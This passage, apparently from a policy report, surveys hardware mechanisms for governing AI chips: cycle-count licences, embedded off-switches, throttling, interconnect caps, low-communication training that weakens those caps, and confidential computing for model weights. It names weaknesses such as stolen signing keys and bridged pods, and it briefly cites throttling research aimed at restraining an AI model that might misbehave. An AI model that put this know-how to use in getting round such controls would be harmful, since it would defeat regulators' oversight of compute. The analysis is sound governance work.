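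Any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power. To keep it, the chip would need memory that it could update constantly but outsiders could not alter, and Petrie does not assume that current chips have such memory.

### What a cycle count can limit

For a chip running at 1.8 GHz, or 1.8 billion cycles a second, a 30-day licence would contain:

30 × 86,400 × 1.8 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles

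Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about six and a half days at that speed. If 100,000 chips each needed a new licence every week, the issuer would have to sign one about every six seconds. A single computer could do that easily, but officials could not review each request at that pace. They would have to approve owners in advance and let software handle the renewals.

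Petrie chose cycles partly because they most closely track time in use, which is easy to write into a regulation. A chip probably also has several clocks, which it can compare to detect tampering. Finer measures would add little when the aim is only to turn a chip on or off.

A cycle allowance also limits total computation. At the H100's peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a 30-day licence permits at most 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 3,900 such licences, so an owner who has received only 1,000 cannot have trained a model above the threshold on those chips.

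The ceiling is loose because an idle chip can use up cycles as fast as a busy one, and cycles are counted the same way for every kind of work. The number of operations per cycle also varies with the chip's design and the precision of the arithmetic, so an issuer would need a different conversion for each model of chip. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives from the RAND report that target particular kinds of work. A meter on link traffic, for example, would mainly restrict jobs spread over several chips.

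A licence measured in clock cycles does not expire on a fixed date. At half the clock speed, a 30-day licence lasts 60 days, though the chip does only about half as much work per day. An owner could also stockpile licences in case the issuer stops granting them. To counter this, Petrie proposes that the issuer require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before granting more. If each chip could hold only one weekly licence in use and one in reserve, a refusal to renew would stop it after at most two weeks at normal speed.

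### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A complete halt also stops any harmless work on the chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) tested graded throttling instead, using a simulator of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. They aimed to restrain an AI model that might misbehave, but an expired licence could trigger the same mechanism.

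A chip can be throttled by restricting its memory system. Shrinking the L2 cache, a shared store of recently used data, to one eighth of its size cut performance by up to 80% when a language model was processing a prompt, but had almost no effect when it was generating the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond cut performance by 80% during generation and hardly at all during prompt processing. A throttle for language models would therefore need both controls. The changes took effect within 80,000 cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond, and required fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage elements, a negligible addition to such a chip.

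Slowing chips is a weaker sanction than stopping them. If a throttle cuts performance by 80%, 5,000 unlicensed chips could still do roughly the work of 1,000 licensed ones, which might be enough for a smuggler with a large stock. The simulations covered the use of finished models rather than training, so the throttle's effect on training speed remains untested.

### What the firmware version depends on

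In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware does all the checks, so the design relies on secure boot and a monotonic counter to keep out altered or outdated versions. But the counter rises only when the owner installs an update, so if the manufacturer signs and releases a flawed version, an owner can keep using it by declining the update that fixes it.

Petrie recommends thorough testing before each release, rewards for researchers who report flaws privately, and attestations that the counter has increased. An issuer could refuse new licences to chips without such an attestation, which would put pressure on ordinary owners but not on someone who had already used the flaw to run without licences.

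The chip also needs protected memory that keeps the number of the last licence when the power is off. Ordinary flash memory is usually easy to rewrite from outside, so Petrie prefers the tiny fuses that already protect the firmware version. Petrie infers that the H100 has suitable memory because Nvidia's public documentation lists secure boot and rollback protection for it. It is unclear how much of this memory is free, and it may be only tens or hundreds of bits.

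Suppose that a chip has 100 unused fuses and each licence burns one. Five years of 30-day licences would use 61, leaving 39 for restarts, or about eight a year. Weekly licences would use about 260 fuses even if the chip never lost power. A limited number of fuses therefore makes long licences more practical, but a regulator who wants to stop chips quickly needs short ones.

Petrie's alternative avoids storing a count by having the chip create a new random request each time it starts. The issuer signs a reply valid only for that request, so old replies can't be reused, but the owner has to contact the issuer after every restart.

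The meters that track how much of its licensed allowance a chip has used also need protection. If their readings disagree, the chip can discard the remaining allowance. Designers can also tie the allowance check to operations that the chip cannot avoid.

Two private keys must stay secret. Anyone who obtained the issuer's key could write valid licences for any chip. A thief or dishonest employee with the manufacturer's firmware key could sign firmware that does not check for licences.

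Petrie accepts that the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attack, but expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That assumption may be adequate for a smuggling ring but is weak for a state. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment up to a year, but acknowledges that the details of the chips' architecture are not public.

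Owners of chips already sold also need a reason to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law where possible, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future exports. These incentives would work on a cloud company that expects to buy more chips, but probably not on someone who holds smuggled ones.

### Off-switches spread through the chip

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that manufacturers would probably have to harden the chips for licences to be used in an emergency shutdown. It also describes a simpler method, in which cooperative operators unplug the AI servers and let others confirm this with cameras, inspections or power readings. Hardened licensing is therefore most useful where inspectors have no access.

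*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a hardware design in which thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each check the licence, instead of relying on a single check in firmware. Each block controls an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and stops performing it when the block's allowance reaches zero. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. To make this harder, designers can place the blocks beside the logic they control and use several different block designs on the same chip.

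Each block works as a dead man's switch that stops unless it keeps receiving approval, so the issuer can shut it down by no longer signing approvals. A remote "off" signal would be unreliable because an owner could disconnect the chip and shield it from radio signals.

When a block needs a licence, it generates a random 128-bit number, and the issuer signs a licence for that number alone. This prevents licences from being reused without requiring the block to store a count. Petrie estimates the chance that a new number matches a previously licensed one at about 10<sup>−25</sup>, assuming 3.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> earlier licences. The stated inputs (a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day, for five years) give about 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> licences, so the chance is ten times smaller. The blocks contain the issuer's public key but no secret that a thief could extract.

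The circuits would take up little space. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Signing the licences would be a greater burden. With the inputs above, the issuer would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second, compared with fewer than two a second for a million chips on weekly firmware licences.

Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Withstanding an open attack by a state is a more ambitious aim, since the state might also have influenced the chips' design or manufacture. The defence against hidden changes is to audit the final design, then take apart and image a random sample of finished chips.

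An update cannot add security blocks to existing chips, and in 2024 Petrie estimated that hardware-based licensing was two to four years away. Both of Petrie's papers describe designs rather than working prototypes, and in April 2026 Ansari called enforcement built into hardware largely theoretical.

### A commercial precedent

Through its On Demand programme, Intel sold fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors with features that customers could unlock by licence. According to TechSpot, these included features for moving data, balancing workloads and protecting software. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* that customers could pay once to unlock a feature permanently or pay according to use.

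Customers complained that they had to pay again to switch on circuits they had already bought. Intel's On Demand programme appears to have ended. Intel archived its public software on 10 November 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the feature is absent from the newer Xeon 6 processors.

On Demand is good evidence that a manufacturer can put licence checks into a commercial processor. It is much weaker evidence that such checks are secure, because the licences controlled optional extras. A customer without a licence still had a working processor, so few would have spent heavily to break the lock. Owners of AI chips would lose far more if a missing licence stopped the whole chip, and would probably resent the arrangement more.

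### Foster's proposal for 2027

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has worked as a particle physicist and designed chips, has long favoured licensing. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he said he wanted to track exported chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper licence. Reuters noted that the second aim would be technically harder.

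Foster later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, whose June 2026 text does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Infobae reports that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Foster also said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the Chip Security Act's requirements, but that assurance concerned chip tracking, not licensing.

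The case for licensing is that it gives a government some control over chips after export. A location check may show that a chip has reached a forbidden country, but the chip keeps working there. A licensed chip would stop working when its allowance ran out, which would also make it less attractive to steal.

Licensing could also benefit sellers. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. Petrie argues that manufacturers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers they could not otherwise supply.

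### Who should hold the issuing key

Opponents object that licensing would give the issuer power over other people's equipment. A blog post by struct (2024) compares the RAND and CNAS proposals to digital rights management, the technology that restricts how people can use films and games they have bought.

The most serious political risk is coercion. A government that issues weekly licences for all the AI chips in an allied country could halt them within days during a trade dispute by not signing renewals. Foreign buyers would have to consider this when choosing a supplier, even if the government promised never to do it.

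Chips could also stop by accident if the licensing system failed. If 100,000 chips renew weekly at evenly spread times and hold no spare licences, a one-day outage at the issuer would stop about 14,000 of them. A large training run could be interrupted much sooner, because its chips depend on one another.

The 2024 firmware design can reduce this risk by storing spare licences. But in the main 2025 design, a chip starts with no allowance each time it is switched on and needs replies to new random numbers, so a power cut followed by a network failure would leave it unusable. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Encrypted copies of the issuer's key also need to be stored in several places, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips.

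Petrie argues that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they have commercial interests such as avoiding bad publicity. They could still distribute licences that a regulator has approved. A licence could require signatures from several parties, to limit the power of any single regulator. The chip would store each party's public key and accept a licence only if it carried enough valid signatures. Petrie gives two thirds of the approved regulators as a possible threshold.

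If *n* parties hold keys and *t* of them must sign each licence, a thief needs *t* keys to forge one, and *n* − *t* + 1 parties can block all licences by refusing to sign. The last column below assumes that each party is unavailable on 1% of days, independently of the others.

| Rule | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to block all licences | Days per year without new licences |
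|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | Less than 0.001 |

Requiring unanimity gives the best protection against theft for a given number of parties, but it lets any one party shut down every chip and causes more outages than a single issuer would. A two-thirds rule reduces all three risks compared with a single issuer if the parties are independent. If they share a software supplier or always vote together, the figures are too optimistic.

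Multi-party signing of licences leaves a gap in the firmware design because the manufacturer alone signs the firmware, which contains the issuers' public keys. Nvidia, or a government able to compel it, could release an update that replaced those keys or removed the licence check. To close the gap, new firmware would also need several signatures.

The 2025 design instead builds the issuers' public keys permanently into the circuits, so no update can replace them. If a private key were stolen, it would remain valid on every chip built to accept it. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

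The hardest choice is whether the exporting government should keep a veto. Suppose the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each hold a key, and any two can approve a licence. If only the United States refused, a Malaysian cloud company could still get a licence, but so could a smuggler's shell company that had deceived the other two governments. If every licence needed an American signature, the United States would keep its control after export, but the Malaysian company would be as exposed to American pressure as with a single issuer.

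## Limits on the links between chips

Limits on the interconnect, the high-speed links that join AI chips into a cluster, restrict how many chips can work on the same job. A licence limits how much work one chip can do, but under interconnect limits each chip can still run at full speed. A buyer could therefore run models for users and train small models, but could not easily train a very large one.

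### Why training needs fast links

In a large training run, the developer divides the chips into groups and gives each group a copy of the model. Each group processes different data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then average their results, update their copies and start the next step. Without the averaging, the copies would diverge, and the developer would have many poorly trained models instead of one good one.

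For a model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters stored at 2 bytes each, the averaging requires every group to send and receive 2 TB. This takes about 2 seconds at 900 GB/s, the total rated speed of an H100's NVLink connections (Nvidia's own links between chips). At 1 GB/s it takes about 33 minutes.

If each step needs 10 seconds of computing and the chips can compute and communicate at the same time, the fast link causes no delay. On the slow link, each step takes 2,000 seconds, so a run planned for 30 days would last more than 16 years.

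Inference needs much less communication than training, because only text has to pass in and out of the group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the two using published data on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. A group of 128 H100s would have to send and receive about 131 GB/s to take part in training, but only about 85 KB/s to answer users' requests. This difference of about 1.5 million times leaves plenty of room for a limit that blocks training and permits inference.

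The bandwidth that a group needs for training is roughly:

bandwidth = b × F / (6 × D)

Here F is the group's speed in operations per second, D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it processes between exchanges, and b is the number of bytes it sends per parameter. The 6 comes from a standard estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For 128 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, with 131,072 tokens between exchanges and 2 bytes per parameter, the formula gives 130 GB/s, which agrees with the figure for Llama.

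The number of parameters cancels out because a larger model takes proportionally longer both to compute and to send, so regulators would not have to change a limit just because models grew. Faster chips raise the bandwidth that training needs, which makes a given limit stricter. Longer gaps between exchanges or better compression reduce the bandwidth needed, which makes the limit weaker.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

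Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed the **fixed set** in their 2024 RAND report. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and gives the pod only a slow connection to anything outside. Chips within the pod communicate freely. A root of trust protects the list of chips that belong to the pod. If a chip detects an extra member or altered firmware, it stops working.

Ansari traces one possible limit, less than 1 GB/s of communication outside an authorised pod, to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. The limit has to apply to the pod as a whole. If each chip in a 128-chip pod could send 1 GB/s, the pod could send 128 GB/s and move 2 TB in 16 seconds.

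The permitted size of a pod depends on how much training a regulator would accept inside it. In the earlier EU example, 10,000 H100s took 29 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At that rate, an isolated pod of 128 would need about six years, and a pod of 1,000 would need less than ten months. Faster chips shorten both times, so the permitted number of chips would have to fall with each new generation.

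Under an **adjustable cap**, chips stay in ordinary clusters, and an authority such as a regulator sets how many may link together. The authority can raise the cap for an approved project and lower it afterwards. Chips check each other's cryptographic identity before exchanging data. They also check the current cap periodically and close any connections that exceed it.

O'Gara and colleagues describe the cap as a limit on how many other chips each chip may communicate with. This does not by itself limit the size of the cluster, because chips with only a few partners each can still form a very large network. In a safer version, the authority would sign a single membership list for the whole cluster, and each chip would refuse partners not on it.

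A fixed set of chips needs no contact with an authority after the sale, so it leaves the customer less dependent on a foreign government. An adjustable cap suits a customer whose needs change, but whoever signs the caps gains some of the power of a licence issuer. Requiring several parties to sign would reduce that power, as it would for licences.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapts the fixed set to chips already in use. Operators would connect pods of about 128 chips through network equipment with a physical switch. One position would allow normal speeds, such as 400 Gb/s, and the other only about 1 Mb/s. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch's position without learning anything about the model or the data. A metal enclosure around each pod would block radio signals from any hidden transmitter.

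The paper estimates that this version would take less than two years to develop. Ansari also rates limits outside the chip as near-term and limits built into chips as speculative. The external version is easy to undo, since a government that left an agreement could replace the network equipment. Built-in limits would be harder to remove, so they are better suited to exports. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a US policy proposal, lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among possible conditions of sale. It recommends phasing in the requirements because some of the mechanisms may need years of research.

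### How encryption enforces a limit

Both designs need a way to exclude chips that do not belong. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all the traffic that leaves a chip and controlling who receives the keys. The exchange could work as follows:

1. Two chips attest to each other, each acting as the other's verifier.
2. Each chip checks that the other is on the membership list.
3. They agree on a session key, a temporary secret that only members of the cluster hold.
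4. The sending chip encrypts each message with the session key and adds a short code that depends on the key and the contents. The receiving chip rejects any message with a wrong code.
5. The session key expires after a set time. Before issuing another, the chips check for a new list or a lower cap.

A chip without the session key cannot read the data or send anything that the other chips will accept, so it cannot contribute to the training run even if someone connects it with the right cable. The manufacturer would write the membership list once if the set of chips is fixed, or the authority would sign each new list if the cap is adjustable.

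The rule has to cover every route off the chip. An AI chip also connects to the server's ordinary processor through PCIe, which could carry the same data more slowly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to this connection if necessary. They also warn that compromising a few devices might be enough to join two pods, whereas getting around licence checks would require defeating them on every chip. An independent meter on each pod's total outgoing traffic would help expose such a breach, and tamper-responsive casings would make it harder.

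Existing products have some of the necessary parts. The H100 has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic for confidential computing on a single chip, but O'Gara and colleagues note that its NVLink ports would probably need similar circuits. Nvidia advertises encryption over NVLink for its next generation, Blackwell. Both kinds of encryption are meant to protect the customer's data and model weights from theft, and the customer can connect as many chips as the product allows. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no chip yet had the kind of bandwidth restriction a fixed set requires.

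Chips without fast encryption circuits could instead challenge one another at random times to prove their identities. This would add almost no traffic but would be less secure, because nothing would protect the data sent between challenges.

### Proving which chips worked together

The same identity checks can provide evidence without limiting the links between chips. A signed usage record shows how much one chip computed, but not which other chips worked on the job. If each chip also recorded the identities of the chips it worked with, a verifier could compare the lists. If a developer declared 10,000 chips for a run but their records listed 10,400, the developer would have to explain the other 400.

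O'Gara and colleagues call this verifiable cluster configuration. It would make selective reporting harder, because an owner could no longer leave some of a cluster's chips out of the total. It would also help regulators measure the full size of a run split among several cloud companies, if the chips in each company's data centre recorded their connections to the others. It would not reveal an undeclared cluster with no links to declared chips. Ma and Forzani mention a related proposal for taps on the network between chips, which would let a verifier observe the traffic itself.

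### Training methods that communicate less

The main doubt about limits on links is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. The best-known method is DiLoCo, from researchers at Google DeepMind. Each group of chips trains alone for many steps, often 100 or more, and then sends only the overall change in each parameter. A central program combines the changes and returns an updated model. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the average bandwidth needed to about one hundredth. Compressing the changes can reduce it further.

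The table applies these savings to the example of 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and 10-second steps. Each column heading gives a cap on each pod's total traffic, and the entries show how many times longer the run would take under that cap than with unlimited bandwidth.

| What each pod exchanges | 1 GB/s | 100 Mb/s | 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data, after every step | 200 | 16,000 | 1.6 million |
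| All the data, every 100 steps | 2 | 160 | 16,000 |
| Data compressed 100-fold, every 100 steps | No delay | 1.6 | 160 |

A limit of 1 GB/s would severely hinder the standard method but would not hinder the last one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar calculation for Llama and gives 1 Mb/s as an illustrative limit, which would make even low-communication training about 100 times slower. When the paper appeared, the evidence for 100-fold compression came from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and the evidence for long gaps between exchanges came mainly from models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

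Larger runs have since made these assumptions look more realistic. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a run with 72 billion parameters, also over ordinary internet connections, in which participants could join and leave at any time. Participants exchanged data infrequently and compressed it heavily, and the paper reports that their chips were still well used. On standard tests, the model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size.

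Whether such a run approached a legal threshold depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. By the six-operations estimate, a model with 72 billion parameters would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations only after training on about 23 trillion tokens. But *Covenant-72B* is strong evidence that slow links no longer limit training to small models.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful comparison with standard training. The researchers divided the chips into eight groups that never waited for one another, and trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. All three matched the quality of models trained in the usual way. The 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for standard training, and the method needed about one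 hundredth of the bandwidth. These runs took place on Google's own network, so they did not test the method over an actual slow connection.

The work was motivated by the need to keep large clusters productive when chips are interrupted. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each interrupted once a year on average, the eight-group method kept 88% of the cluster's capacity in useful work, compared with 58% for an adaptable version of standard training. Developers of very large clusters therefore have a commercial reason to improve low-communication methods, whether or not anyone limits their links.

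Even with methods that reduce communication, slow connections can leave chips idle or make the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on simulated home-internet speeds. With DiLoCo exchanging data every 100 steps, the chips were busy only 36% of the time at 100 Mb/s and 53% at 200 Mb/s. Exchanging every 500 steps raised these figures to 74% and 85%, but after 10 billion tokens the model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was 22.67 instead of 18.65. The paper's own method reduces the waiting by removing the points at which all the groups must stop and synchronise.

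*NoLoCo* (2025) had already removed the exchange among all groups. With 32 workers connected at 100 Mb/s, its training steps were four times as fast as DiLoCo's and 351 times as fast as those of a standard method that divides the model among all the chips. A regulator who tested a 100 Mb/s limit only against the standard method would greatly overestimate how much the limit slows training.

These results rule out 1 GB/s as a durable limit on training and make 100 Mb/s doubtful. A limit near 1 Mb/s could still work, but it would suit only a narrow range of uses. At that speed, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. The proposed network switch would therefore occasionally allow full speed, such as once every 48 hours, and inspectors would need assurance that the operator used that time only to load declared files. Pods that produce images or video might also need more bandwidth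 than the limit allows. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop frontier training without harming other large-scale computing.

Developers can also divide a model by layers, so that each pod handles a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next pod. This needs less bandwidth than averaging all the parameters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* tests its limit against a hypothetical run of this type across 128 pods. At 1 Mb/s, the run would process 12.5 tokens a second. Even if the intermediate results were compressed 100-fold, the run would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

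Changes in how developers train models may be a greater problem than further compression. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data, and generating text is inference, which a limit on links is designed to permit. If inference took up most of the computation in a training run, isolated pods could do most of the run at full speed and send only text to the few chips that update the weights. Restricting those chips would still help, but the size of one pod would no longer reliably indicate the size of the run.

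*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that fixed sets may bring modest benefits in the near term, mainly through limits on infrastructure, and that these benefits may fade quickly as distributed training improves. Distributed training can also fall outside legal definitions. According to Ansari, the revoked US executive order required companies to report a computing cluster only if its internal network was faster than 100 Gb/s. A training run spread over home-internet connections would not have met that definition, however many chips it used.

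### Where to put the rule

Four parts of a cluster could monitor connections or enforce a limit. The parts with the most information about the cluster are generally not the most secure.

| Location | Connections it has information about | Security |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | The chips with which it exchanges data | Strongest, because the check can use the chip's own root of trust |
| Network card | Traffic entering and leaving its server, but not NVLink traffic inside the server | Moderate: it is a separate part, so the chip must refuse to work with an unapproved card |
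| Switch | The devices plugged into it, but not the rest of the network | Moderate: inspectors can examine it easily, but must also check for other cables |
| Management software | The layout of the whole cluster | Weakest, because it runs on machines that the owner controls |

Nvidia already offers management tools that report on a cluster's chips and network. O'Gara and colleagues consider such software the easiest option for a cooperative operator, but doubt that it could enforce a limit without leaving easy ways around it. The software could give a domestic regulator an initial description of a cluster, which the regulator could then check against the chips' signed records.

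The chip is the best place to enforce the limits, but it takes the longest to change. In *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that new built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work to displace older chips in frontier AI development. They see the network card as a promising alternative because another company might be able to modify it. Their flexHEG design also includes encrypted links for forming clusters. A network card and a switch would cover traffic between servers, which may be enough if the permitted pod is no smaller than one server.

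### Failed chips and mixed suppliers

Chips in large clusters fail too often for a membership list to stay fixed for years. If 3% of chips failed permanently each year, a 128-chip pod would lose about four a year, and a fleet of 100,000 would need about eight replacements a day. O'Gara and colleagues expect chip failures to be a particular problem for the fixed set, and list secure replacement as an open question.

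The manufacturer or regulator could sign a new list that removes the failed chip's identity and adds its replacement. Every chip would use a monotonic counter to reject older lists, as it does with older firmware. The owner would have to return or destroy the failed chip, because otherwise they could get an extra chip by falsely reporting a failure. The manufacturer could also include a few inactive spares in each pod, so that repairs wouldn't have to wait for a signature.

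An adjustable cap makes it easier to replace a failed chip, since the owner can disconnect it and connect another without changing the total. The new chip still needs a certificate that the others recognise, which is straightforward if the same company made them all. But data centres combine network equipment from several suppliers, such as Nvidia and Broadcom, and arrange it in different ways. A limit that works across these setups would need a common format for certificates and session keys, and a rule for equipment that supports neither.

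Low-communication training also makes mixed equipment more useful to developers. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on groups of chips that included two types of Google's TPUs. The slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest, before they added further variation. The groups did not have to wait for one another, and the model scored about as well as one whose groups did. A developer could therefore combine new chips that have a cap with older chips that lack one. The cap could restrict the whole run only if the new chips counted the older chips or refused to connect to them.

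## Keeping model weights encrypted while a chip uses them

The encryption that could cap the size of a cluster can also protect the model running on it. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, contain most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copied the weights would avoid that expense. To run the copy, the thief would need only enough chips and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. Running it would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

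An AI company can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them, but it cannot monitor a stolen copy of its model or take it back. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. Theft would also bypass most of the mechanisms described so far, because a state that steals a trained model does not need the large training cluster that export controls, meters and link limits are meant to restrict.

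Protecting a model's weights does not protect the methods used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a developer can keep weights on a few secure servers, whereas research insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Those insights are also valuable, since better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

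### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption in storage and on the internet; a log of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; keys in a dedicated management system |
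| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few copies; staff use the weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, or a sealed device that cannot output the weights |

Confidential computing, which also protects weights in use, first appears at SL4. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that the version for AI chips was not ready for production. RAND also concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

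### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose a developer rents AI chips from a cloud company and wants to run a model there without letting the cloud company copy it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how Nvidia's chips support this. With the developer's own steps added, the sequence is:

1. The developer encrypts the weights on its own machines and uploads the encrypted file. It keeps the decryption key on a key server that it controls.
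2. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the server's ordinary processor encrypts with a temporary key. The cloud company's own software cannot read that memory.
3. The AI chip completes secure boot. Its firmware and the virtual machine then agree on a session key, using a method that does not reveal the key to anyone watching the connection.
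4. The processor and the AI chip each produce signed measurements. A verifier, such as Nvidia's remote attestation service, compares them with the values for approved hardware and software.
5. If everything matches, the developer's key server releases the decryption key to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with the session key and sends them to the AI chip. The chip decrypts them in its own protected memory and starts answering requests.
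7. When the job ends, the system clears the AI chip's memory and destroys the temporary keys. The encrypted file is still in storage, but it is useless without the developer's key.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the AI chip's protection works only with a CPU that has matching features, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The developer therefore has to trust the CPU's maker as well as Nvidia.

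| Key | Who or what holds it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decryption key | The developer, then also the virtual machine after attestation | Unlocks the weights |
| AI chip's device key | The AI chip, from manufacture | Signs the chip's attestation |
| Processor's attestation key | The Intel or AMD processor | Signs the virtual machine's attestation |
| Memory key | The processor | Encrypts the virtual machine's memory |
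| Session key | The virtual machine and the AI chip | Encrypts traffic between them |
| Firmware signing key | Nvidia | Approves the AI chip's firmware |

The cloud company holds none of these keys but can still cut the power or the network connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the system is not meant to prevent such interruptions.

A chip cannot do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the phrase "encrypted while in use" is not strictly accurate. According to Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential-computing software, an H100 decrypts its inputs as they arrive and then processes everything unencrypted. The chip protects the decrypted weights by blocking outside access to its memory, and the weights are encrypted again whenever they leave the chip.

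RAND says the approved code should output only the model's answers. Even a function that returned a single weight would be too permissive, because repeated calls would return them all. RAND also wants the weight key generated inside the trusted execution environment and stored only there. In the sequence above, the developer keeps a copy outside so that it can start more servers, but a thief who took that copy and the encrypted file could decrypt the weights without attacking a chip. The key server therefore needs as much protection as the weights.

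### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Nvidia has extended the protected area with each generation, from a single AI chip to a whole rack.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin (NVL72 rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor's memory | Encrypted by an Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted by an Intel or AMD processor | Nvidia's own Vera processor has confidential computing functions |
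| AI chip's own memory | Outside access blocked; data decrypted on arrival | Outside access blocked; data decrypted on arrival | Protected, but the encryption claims concern data in transit |
| Path to the host processor | Encrypted, through a shared staging area | Encrypted, through a staging area or directly | Encrypted |
| Links between AI chips | Unencrypted in the eight-chip mode | Encrypted for up to eight chips | Encrypted across 72 chips |

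On Hopper, the AI chip cannot read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the two exchange encrypted data through a staging area called a bounce buffer. Both count the messages so that an old one isn't accepted as new. With a compatible processor, Blackwell can skip the bounce buffer and encrypt data directly on the connection, which is faster.

Nvidia left the links between chips unencrypted in Hopper's eight-chip mode to improve performance. Weights and intermediate results therefore cross those links in readable form, and their safety depends on nobody tampering with the server. Blackwell encrypts the links within a group of eight chips.

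Eight chips may not be enough for a large model. Eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each hold 640 GB, so 1 TB of weights would not fit in one group, and the developer would need separate encryption for traffic between servers. Vera Rubin addresses this by protecting 72 AI chips and 36 processors together. The trade publication StorageReview reports that the rack encrypts data in transit on every bus. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, Nvidia also designed the Vera processor. This simplifies the engineering, but it means the developer must trust one company for both of the parts used to verify the machine.

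Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* measures how much confidential computing slows Blackwell chips. Nvidia ran Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server with and without confidential computing, testing 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Confidential computing reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 1.0% to 7.5%.

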